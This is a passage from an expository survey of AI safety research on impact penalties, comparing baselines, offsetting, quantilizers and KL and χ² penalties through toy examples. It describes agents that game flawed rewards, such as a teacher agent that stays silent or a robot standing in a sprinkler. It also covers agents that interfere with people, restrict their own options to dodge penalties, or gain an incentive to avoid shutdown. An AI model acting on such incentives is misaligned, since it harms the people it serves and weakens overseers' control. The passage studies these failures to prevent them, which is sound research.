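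The test gives sensible answers in both examples, but it classifies effects by their place in a chain of causes rather than by whether people want them. Traffic noise is a consequence of completing a road, but the residents would probably like the agent to reduce it. Conversely, a builder's robot might open a gate only to let lorries through. If residents start using it as a short cut, closing it takes away a route they have come to rely on.

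In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting but rewarding every state in which the task is complete. In the vase example, the agent might earn 3 points for each step in which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points once. If the penalty is 2 points a step, keeping the vase safe for 18 steps scores 54 − 36 = 18, while putting it back after two steps scores about 2. The agent keeps the vase safe as long as the reward for each step exceeds the penalty.

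Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other harm in the completed state. In the vase example, the surplus of 1 point a step would outweigh any additional damage penalized at less than 1 point a step. Second, many tasks have no distinct completed state. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

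### Using a causal graph

As an alternative, Lindner and colleagues suggest finding the task's consequences in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, its consequences are that state's direct effects, called its "children". The designer would choose a baseline that prevents the agent from interfering with those children but allows it to offset other effects.

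In the shopping example, arrows run from the open door to both the robot's arrival at the shop and the broken vase. Neither the door nor the vase is a child of the arrival, so the robot may close the door. In the rescue example, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase whole", so "vase whole" is protected.

This method needs a causal graph of how the agent and its environment interact. Lindner and colleagues say the main difficulty is telling which states the completed task causes and which could have occurred anyway. A designer can draw the graph by hand for a grid, but for a robot in a town it would have to cover many effects that nobody has listed. Impact penalties were supposed to avoid the need to list them.

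Lindner and colleagues also leave open what to do when a task has no goal state and the agent collects reward bit by bit. Suppose a robot earns a little reward for every object it tidies and every surface it dusts. Moving a book from the table to a shelf completes one part of the work and also lets the robot dust the table. Because this effect is both a consequence and a means, it is unclear under the test whether the robot may put the book back. They suggest that such cases could be formalized with causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph.

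Even when a task has a clear goal, it is unclear how far down the graph the protection should reach. Suppose an AI cures a patient who dies in the baseline. The patient's survival is a direct consequence of the cure, but returning to work is a consequence of surviving. If the baseline protects only direct consequences, the agent may still benefit from keeping the patient alive but confined to bed, because the patient does not work in the baseline either. Protecting everything further down the graph would prevent that, but it would also forbid the agent to reduce the traffic noise from a finished road, and after a few years it might cover most of what happens in the town.

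### Counting only effects that happen

*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* proposes a rule that doesn't require the designer to separate means from consequences. At each step of a plan, the agent simulates what follows if it acts and what follows if it does nothing from then on. It notes the side effects that occur only if it acts, then counts those that also occur at the same time in the complete plan.

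In the post's example, an agent pushes a vase off a table and is certain to catch it. If the agent stopped after the push, the vase would break. But its full plan includes the catch, so the break never happens and the agent isn't penalized for it.

The rule gives the desired results in the earlier examples. If the robot closes the front door behind it, the vase in the hall doesn't break and there is nothing to count, but if it leaves the door open, the broken vase counts. When the robot beside the conveyor belt considers putting the vase back, the simulation shows that the vase will break only if the robot does so, and the penalty counts the break in full. A temporarily blocked ramp also counts if blocked ramps are on the list of side effects, because the blockage really happens.

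The rule assumes that the agent can simulate these futures exactly, has a reasonable way to identify side effects, and carries out the repairs in its plan. If the robot that poured paint water on the lawn later skipped the rinse, it would avoid a penalty for the pouring unless someone revised the calculation. The post acknowledges that an agent could also escape the penalty by getting a person to do the damage, because the rule is meant not to hold the agent responsible for other people's choices.

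## Changing the baseline: which gaps close and which open

An impact penalty compares the actual world with a baseline world, and the choice of baseline largely determines whether an agent gains by undoing an effect. Researchers have changed the baseline several times, usually to remove a bad incentive that the previous one had created.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Early methods compared the world with its starting state, which works well if only the agent changes anything. To test this baseline in a world that also changes on its own, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid that resembles a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After every action, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square closer to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. Pushing the sushi off the belt on the way doesn't change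 the number of steps the agent needs, and the designer wants it to leave the sushi alone.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reaching the baseline | left the sushi | left the sushi | left the sushi |
| Relative reachability | took the sushi | left the sushi | left the sushi |
| Attainable utility | took the sushi | left the sushi | left the sushi |

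On a scale where 1 means leaving the sushi and 0 means taking it, the agent without a penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route. Agents with the two penalties that failed scored 0. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized when the person eats, since it can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, so it avoids the penalty by preventing the meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

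The first measure passed because its penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice of route. The agent can't get back to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the grid.

Taking someone's lunch is a minor harm, but the same incentive could be dangerous in a capable agent. Krakovna warned in the interview that such an agent might try to control its surroundings to keep them stable and stop people from using up options. In her 2018 paper, she also expected interference from the method by Shah and colleagues that infers people's preferences from the starting state. The starting-state baseline did have one success in a separate grid, where none of the agents using it disabled the off switch.

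### Never having acted

The initial inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi, because the person eats it in the baseline too. But it gives an agent that has saved a vase from the belt a reason to put it back.

The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer the agent works. After five years, a household robot's impact would be measured against a household that had managed without a robot for five years. Krakovna said in the interview that this no longer seemed like the right comparison for an agent that acts continuously.

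A more technical problem is that the penalty depends on the time. If a resident eats the toast at 8:05 in the baseline, a kitchen with toast on the plate matches the baseline at 8:00 but not at 8:10. Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends on the current state, so the designer has to either include the time in the state or compare every state with one drawn at random from the baseline's future. The second option makes the penalty less precise.

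### The open door

The stepwise inaction baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back, and with rollouts it also counts delayed effects. Krakovna considered it the best choice for a while, but she and her colleagues rejected it in their 2020 paper because of the case of a robot that goes to the shop and leaves the front door open.

Suppose the robot earns 50 for reaching the shop, loses 1 for each extra step, and receives a penalty of 20 if the vase breaks. The penalty tracks only the vase, and the rollouts are long enough to include the wind knocking it over. After opening the door, the robot can walk on or close the door first.

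| Action | Vase if the robot then stops | Vase if it had done nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | broken | whole | 20 |
| Walk on, leaving it open | broken | broken | 0 |
| Or close it | whole | broken | 20, or 0 if only losses count |
| Then walk on | whole | whole | 0 |

The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Leaving it open scores 50 − 20 = 30. Closing it scores 49 − 20 = 29 if the penalty counts only losses, and 49 − 40 = 9 if it counts every change. No weight λ makes closing the door the better plan, and if the penalty for a broken vase is above 50, the robot stays at home.

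With the initial inaction baseline and one comparison at the end, leaving the door open still scores 30, but closing it scores 49. The vase is intact in the baseline, so the robot avoids the entire penalty by keeping it intact.

### The red light

The same flaw is more serious in a car. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for driving from one end of a straight road to the other. Once the car is moving, it keeps rolling at the same speed if the agent does nothing. A pedestrian will be crossing at a red light ahead. The agent loses 40 points for hitting the pedestrian, while stopping at the light takes two extra steps and loses 1 point for each.

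| Action | Pedestrian if the agent then does nothing | Pedestrian if it had done nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | hit | safe | 40 |
| Roll through the light | hit | hit | 0 |
| Or brake | safe | hit | 40, or 0 if only losses count |
| Drive on when the road is clear | safe | safe | 0 |

Running the light scores 50 − 40 = 10. Braking scores 48 − 40 = 8 if only losses count, and −32 if every change counts. A penalty above 50 makes the agent stay parked, but no penalty of any size makes it drive and brake. With the initial inaction baseline, running the light still scores 10, but braking scores 48.

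A designer might try to fix this by refunding the 40 points when the agent brakes. But the refund would have to go to any action that brings the outcome back towards what it would have been without the agent, so the agent would also earn one for undoing its task by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues identified this trade-off. The agent gets no credit for repairs under the stepwise baseline, but gets credit for all of them under the initial inaction baseline, including those nobody wants.

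The stepwise baseline does encourage precautions. If the robot can move the vase into a cupboard before it opens the door, opening the door does no harm, and the robot scores 48 if the move takes two steps. Similarly, the car could delay setting off so that the road will be clear. The failure occurs only when the agent has to start something harmful and correct it later. Driving often requires this, because almost any moving car will eventually hit something if nobody steers.

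### Rewarding the finished task

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step in which the task remains done. They argue that a designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but can reasonably be expected to describe the finished task.

The vase grid's single reward for rescuing the vase was flawed even without a penalty. In the interview, Krakovna said that the agent in her first version of the grid kept moving the vase off the belt and back on to collect the reward repeatedly. She stopped this by changing the layout so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back.

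Lindner and colleagues object that this reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a safe vase earns x points a step and incurs an impact penalty of 2 points a step. The agent gets x − 2 points a step if it keeps the vase safe and nothing if it puts the vase back and lets it break, so x must be greater than 2 for the agent to prefer keeping it safe. If reward and penalty both stop when someone switches the agent off, it loses those x − 2 points at every step after the shutdown.

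Describing the finished task can also be difficult. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People live longer and do new things, and the reward would have to cover all these consequences to protect them from offsetting. Krakovna agreed. If an agent builds a nuclear power station, she wants it to clean up the pollution without undoing the benefits, and she thought that telling pollution from benefits might require information about human preferences.

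### Restarting the comparison after each reward

If the designer can't write such a reward, they can instead restart the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The penalty then compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since its last reward.

This variant handles both standard examples. When the robot takes the vase off the belt, it earns its reward and the baseline restarts with the vase safe, so putting the vase back would be a departure from the baseline. In the shop example, the robot earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still starts before it opened the door. A vase broken because the door was left open would therefore count toward the penalty, so the robot closes the door.

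The method depends on rewards that arrive only when the agent completes a task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the robot earned one for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and closing the door would bring no further credit. If a robot earns a small reward for every object it tidies, the baseline restarts so often that the method is nearly the same as the stepwise baseline. If rewards are very rare, the method is nearly the same as the initial inaction baseline.

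Catching delayed effects also requires a rollout at each restart. Suppose the weeding robot earns its reward when the drive is clear, while a slow herbicide that will kill the hedge is still in the soil. A comparison of current states would show a live hedge in both worlds, and the new baseline would then include the herbicide. A long enough rollout at the restart adds the dead hedge to the penalty, but digging out the herbicide reduces that penalty only if the robot does it before collecting the reward.

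Restarting also doesn't prevent offsetting that the agent arranges in advance. If the robot moves the vase to the sloping shelf, the vase breaks in the rollout at the restart, just as it would have on the belt. The robot incurs no penalty for that outcome, so it still prefers the sloping shelf to the level one. In the interview, Krakovna called this way of restarting "kind of ad hoc" and said she had no satisfying answer to the choice of baseline.

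### Filtering future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also used initial inaction as the baseline for their 2020 method, which gives the agent a bonus for being able to do an unknown future task. In their experiments, the future task was to reach a randomly chosen state.

Such a bonus rewards interference, as a simplified version of the sushi example shows. Suppose the dish is either full or empty, and each state is equally likely to be the goal of the future task. Reaching a goal in n steps is worth γ^n, where γ = 0.9. If the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can achieve "empty" at once but never "full", so its average ability is 0.5. If the agent has taken the sushi, it can achieve "full" at once and "empty" in one step, by handing the sushi over, so its average ability is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

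To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one earns the bonus only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the value is

γ^max(n, m)

The reference agent starts with an empty dish, so it can never achieve "full", and that task is worth nothing to the real agent. The "empty" task is still worth 1 if the real agent left the sushi alone and 0.9 if it took the sushi.

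| What the agent did | Ability without the filter | Ability with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person eat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Took the sushi | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Krakovna and colleagues also formally defined an interference incentive. The agent has one if, with no task to do, it could earn more from the bonus by departing from the default policy. They proved that the filtered bonus never creates this incentive in deterministic environments. In the formula, max(n, m) is at least m, so the agent can never do better than the reference agent, and it does as well if it follows the default policy.

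The tests of the method used five grids. Three are the sushi grid, a grid with a vase on the shortest path, and the grid with a box that the agent can push into a corner. In the other two, the agent collects two or three coins and can move the same number of boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered or caused a side effect.

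| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Neural network, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

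The filter made a difference only in the sushi grid, the only grid where something changes without the agent. The exact method needed too much memory for the grid with three coins. The neural network, which estimates how well the agent could reach any given goal, could handle that grid, but the agent using it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

In their earlier experiments, the researchers tuned the weight on the bonus against a score hidden from the agent. Here they chose it more realistically, taking the highest weight at which the agent still earned full reward on its current task, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. A designer could use this rule outside a toy grid, provided it is safe to try the weights.

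None of the five grids contains a delayed effect or a reason for offsetting, so the case for initial inaction over the stepwise baseline rests on the door example, which is convincing but which the researchers didn't test. When nothing happens by chance, the filtered bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with only losses counted, so it also gives the agent a reason to put a rescued vase back. The suggested reward for each step with an intact vase is supposed to outweigh that incentive.

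### When the default depends on chance

The proof does not cover environments with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person knock it over in those cases and leave the vase alone in the rest.

Suppose a future task requires the vase, and ignore the time it takes. The agent earns the bonus only if both it and the reference agent still have a whole vase. If chance events occur independently in the two worlds, an idle agent has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of the bonus, while an agent that keeps the person out has a 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 chance, so the agent again gains by interfering. If the same chance events occur in both worlds, the chance of the bonus is 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

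A simulator can repeat the same chance events by reusing the random numbers that produced them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, since nobody can rerun real events to find out whether the person would have bumped into the vase.

The remedy proposed for chaotic weather, comparing overall probabilities, doesn't solve this problem. If the agent prevented the person's accidents but broke the vase itself in another 10% of cases, the overall chance of a broken vase would still be 10%. The penalty would show no difference, even though the agent had both interfered and done damage.

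### When doing nothing is dangerous

The filter that exempts the person's meal also exempts everything else that inaction would have destroyed, such as the coffee in the car on the winding road.

Lindner and colleagues point out that this is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel at that moment. If the penalty counts any change, it also discourages careful driving. Suppose a journey needs 100 steering corrections, each preventing a crash that the penalty measures as an impact of 10. Driving safely then incurs a total penalty of 1,000, while letting go of the wheel incurs none.

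The initial inaction baseline avoids this if the car starts out parked, since a parked car harms nobody. But Lindner and colleagues note that the baseline fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. In the baseline, the car then crashes within seconds, so for the rest of the journey the penalty doesn't count any harm the crash would also have caused.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the system itself. Krakovna and colleagues say it should be what happens by default, however bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Their view makes sense for a robot standing in a room while someone else eats sushi, but much less for a driver, who would cause a crash by letting go of the wheel.

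A safer default is hard to define in general. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road, but that only makes sense for driving, and they wanted a baseline that doesn't depend on the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy for each application, but this takes time and isn't always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's related idea of comparing the performance of an agent that can hand any decision to a human with that of an agent that always does. A designer could adapt this idea to impact by comparing the car's journey with one in which a human drives, but the agent would then need a good model of how that person drives.

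### Agents that restrict themselves

Penalties on ability have another weakness that changing the baseline doesn't remove. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, starts from his earlier finding that such a penalty can give an agent a reason to restrict its own future actions, which makes the agent time-inconsistent.

Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button for a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The robot starts seven steps from the button, so the goal's attainable value is 0.48. Its work takes it to within three steps of the button, where the value is 0.73, and back again. AUP with the stepwise baseline counts both changes, so each round trip adds about 0.50 to the total penalty, and ten trips add about 5.

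Now suppose the robot can bolt a gate in front of the button for 100 steps. Doing so reduces the attainable value almost to zero and incurs a single penalty of about 0.48. While the gate is shut, walking towards it doesn't help the robot press the button any sooner, because the robot would still have to wait for the gate to open. The ten trips, which take 80 steps in all, therefore incur no further penalty. The robot saves about 4.5 points by removing an ability it never intended to use.

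The designer loses a way of detecting harm. If the auxiliary goal were to put flowers in a vase behind the gate, the robot could smash that vase from outside once the gate was shut. The penalty would be at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, because the robot had already given up nearly all of the goal's value.

Armstrong argues that this loophole arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not because the stepwise baseline resets at every step. The agent can change how well it could do by changing which actions are available. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the robot would still restrict itself, but only enough to keep the button seven steps away.

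A distance over tracked variables doesn't depend on the agent's possible actions, so it doesn't create this incentive. But it requires the list of variables that penalties on ability were meant to replace. Armstrong adds that a designer can describe the bolted gate either as a restriction on the robot's actions or as a new state of the world. Under the second description, the robot is technically time-consistent, but it still bolts the gate.

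### Baselines in recent work

The table compares the baselines, assuming that nothing happens by chance and that the stepwise and restarted versions use long enough rollouts.

| Baseline | Reason to interfere with others | Reason to undo the task | Reason to repair delayed harm | Ignores harm that inaction would also cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | in some tasks | yes | no |
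| Initial inaction | no | yes | yes | yes, including a crash already under way at the start |
| Initial inaction, with reward for every finished state | no | no, if the reward exceeds the penalty | yes | yes, including a crash already under way at the start |
| Inaction since the last reward | no | only by arranging it in advance | until the next reward | yes, including a crash already under way at a restart |
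| Stepwise inaction | no | only by arranging it in advance | no | yes, whenever letting go is dangerous |

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 compare one action at a time with an alternative, as the stepwise baseline does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses stepwise inaction mainly so that the penalty for one action can't keep accumulating.

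Their experiments show an unusually clear case of harmful inaction. They are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, and smashing vats can shorten its path. In the simplest grid, 3.8% of vats survived without an impact penalty, compared with 99.5% with one. In a version with a person trapped in the vat, the agent without a penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, it did so in 0.3%. The person also stays trapped in the baseline, so leaving them there has no measured impact, but smashing the vat does.

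Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a second reward term that estimates how much each action helps or harms the other person compared with doing nothing. The rescue rate then rose to 99.8%. The term counts gains as well as losses, so it could in principle also give the agent credit for closing a door to protect someone else's vase. The grids don't test this, because smashing a vat does its damage at once.

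*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the expected harm from each outcome and measures harm against a reference action. The designer can fix that action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. In medicine, for example, the reference could be a less invasive treatment instead of no treatment, which is sensible when doing nothing is dangerous. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise lets a contract specify what counts as doing nothing.

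A better reference action doesn't resolve the trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting, and none of the four proposals is meant to. The method by Overman and Bayati can even discourage repairs. If the cautious default is to stand still and an overseer scores closing the door higher, closing the door raises the penalty.

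## Restricting the actions the agent considers

The repairs so far change how a penalty measures effects. A designer can instead restrict the plans an agent may choose, for example to those a human might try.

### Acting as a human would

An imitator learns from records of what people did and acts as they would, at about the same frequencies. If one human road design in a million drains the hill, a good imitator will drain it in about one design in a million, even if that design scores highly, because the imitator doesn't choose by score. It will rarely use the loophole even if nobody knows the loophole exists. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in a reward function, but shouldn't often commit them.

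Imitating humans protects against harms that humans rarely cause, however severe, but not against those they cause often. If one gardener in ten clears a drive with a slow herbicide that kills the hedge a year later, the imitator uses it on one drive in ten. A designer could delete the demonstrations that ended badly, but the records probably stop when the drive is clear, long before the hedge dies. Unlike an agent with a short penalty window, the imitator has no preference for slow methods, but it still uses them as often as humans do.

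The imitator may also act far more often than any human. If one gardener in ten kills a hedge, a town with a hundred gardeners ends up with ten dead hedges, while a company that runs the imitator in a million gardens ends up with 100,000.

### Quantilizers

A pure imitator is also no better at the task than the people it copies. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. To illustrate the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

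A quantilizer scores the plans a human might choose, keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often humans choose it. If q is 1, it imitates humans, and as q approaches zero, it tends toward always picking the highest-scoring plan humans ever use.

Let D(a) be the probability that the human demonstrator chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Plans outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Plans inside it keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each one grows by a factor of 1/q. A plan on the boundary grows by less. For every plan, therefore, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and no harm is negative, then

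Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human's, even if nobody can measure that harm. If q is 0.01 and the human's risk is one in a million, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand.

A loophole reaches this limit because it outscores the other plans and so always lands in the top fraction. The table shows how often a quantilizer would drain the hill if humans do so once in a million designs:

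| q | Chance of the drained cutting |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | certain |

### When the guarantee holds

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits a plan's true value into the agent's score and an implicit part that the score omits. The designer knows only that the implicit part averages at least −k over the demonstrations. If the implicit part is never positive, a quantilizer's true value is on average at least its score minus k/q. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions. A strategy that sometimes picks a plan humans never use has no guarantee, because the demonstrations provide no information about that plan.

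The result changes if omitted effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of all human routes restore a marsh, gaining 100 points, and the other half drain wells, losing 100, so the omitted effects average zero. If the routes that drain wells are cheaper, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 chooses only those, for an average of −100. The bound on harm still holds, since average harm has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey proves that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee when the implicit part has no upper or lower limit.

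*When to use quantilization* adds that lowering q is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions do much better than the rest. Otherwise, imitation is the best choice.

Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and full optimisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In another, an agent could score at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The full optimisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. One likely reason the results fell short of the theory is that these quantilizers were neural networks trained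 on a few hundred or a few thousand human runs, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

### Many small choices

The bound applies to a single choice, so it grows when the agent makes several in a row. Suppose an engineer draining a hill makes three decisions in turn: to go through the hill, to dig below the water table, and to keep the cutting dry with permanent pumps. One human in a hundred makes each decision, given the ones before, so one in a million makes all three. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans with q at 0.01 makes all three in at most one of 10,000 designs. But if it chooses each step separately with the same q, and each of these decisions leads to the highest score, it makes all three every time. The bound has grown from 1/q, which is 100, to 1/q³, which is a million.

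To keep the total factor at 100, the designer has to raise q to about 0.22 for three steps and about 0.955 for a hundred. At 0.955, the agent discards only the worst 4.5% of human actions at each step, so it does little more than imitate humans.

The risk grows more slowly if each step can cause harm on its own. If a human has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm at each step, the human's total risk over 1,000 steps is about 0.1%, and the quantilizer's is at most 10%. Ranking complete plans avoids this compounding, but the agent then has to commit to a plan at the start, and the designer needs a good model of which complete plans humans would make.

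### Penalties for departing from an imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a softer restriction. They train a model to predict human text, which makes it an imitator, then train it further by reinforcement learning, subtracting from its reward a penalty for departing from the imitator. This penalty resembles an impact penalty, but it compares the agent's choices with human choices rather than the world with a baseline.

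The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and the imitator with probability β(a), it is

KL = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

If the agent always takes an action that the imitator takes with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. This is 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred and 13.8 when p is one in a million. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite.

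A limit on the divergence allows more than a quantilizer does, because the divergence is an average. With a budget of 5 nats, an agent can do a one-in-a-million action about 41% of the time. A quantilizer that can raise probabilities by up to the equivalent factor, e⁵ or about 148, could do it at most 0.015% of the time.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a deeper problem: the imitator is only a model of the humans. Suppose people never smash vases on purpose, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns smashing a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that smashes one vase in a thousand has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the humans.

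The gap is largest in new situations. Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every program that might have produced the recorded behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Suppose the records contain no snow. For every program that describes human behaviour, there is a longer one that describes the same behaviour until the first snowfall and then maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the records equally well, so no amount of snow-free data changes their relative weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. The agent can therefore switch to maximising reward when it first snows, and its total divergence from the imitator will be only about 14 nats, however long it continues. A real planning program would need many more than 20 bits, but its length doesn't depend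 on how many demonstrations the imitator was trained on.

More data helps only by making new situations harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as experience accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences.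 After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the plain imitator's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

Ten nats correspond to a behaviour that the imitator shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. They also found that longer conversations with the same budget had at least as high a share of silences, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

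The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern while incurring little penalty. It doesn't show that plans with nearly the highest reward are usually simple, which the theorem also requires, and Mixtral is very different from the idealised imitator.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives the safe road 70% and the drained cutting 30%, while another gives the safe road 100%. The cautious imitator gives the safe road 70% and the cutting zero, and asks a human what to do the remaining 30% of the time.

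If the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator then also applies to its divergence from the humans. So if humans would never drain the hill, the agent can't either.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. The imitator won't act without help when the explanations disagree about everything. An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time, though a person may still have to be available throughout.

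### Which departures to penalise

The divergence can cover the agent's choices or the situations it ends up in. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the second, measured with χ² instead of KL. The advantage of χ² is easiest to see with rare behaviour, such as that of the automated cars that block a motorway ramp half the time:

| How often human drivers block it | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
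| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 2,499 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 249,999 |

If the behaviour becomes a hundred times rarer among humans, χ² grows about a hundredfold, while KL rises by only 2.3. A χ² penalty therefore discourages precisely the loopholes humans hardly ever use.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that the flawed reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the base policy's behaviour. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

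gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the flawed reward by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 24, the guaranteed minimum is about −1.2, so the agent may have made things worse. The formula also suggests a weight for the penalty, which is larger when the correlation is weaker. But designers rarely know r, because calculating it requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices of action can give such a guarantee in general, because small changes in action can add up, as with the insulin doses.

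For pandemic control and blood glucose, penalising visited states instead of choices of action mattered more than using χ² instead of KL. The glucose score with KL on visited states and actions was −48.9 thousand, almost as good as with χ² and far better than with either penalty on choice of action.

In a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, χ² made the larger difference. The flawed reward also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes looked watered. The base policy's true reward was 5.86, and optimising the flawed reward lowered it to 2.35. A penalty on visited states and actions raised it to 6.86 with KL and 9.17 with χ². In a chatbot task, where each response counts as a single step and the two comparisons are the same, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking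 with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

A χ² penalty would make the silent teacher much less attractive, since always taking an action with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 gives a divergence of about 22,000. But the penalty still depends on the imitator's estimate of how rare an action is. If the imitator is uncertain about what engineers do in unfamiliar terrain and assigns a 10% probability to pumping out a hill, χ² is only 9. Neither divergence discourages harm that the base policy does regularly.

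### Limiting how far ahead the agent optimises

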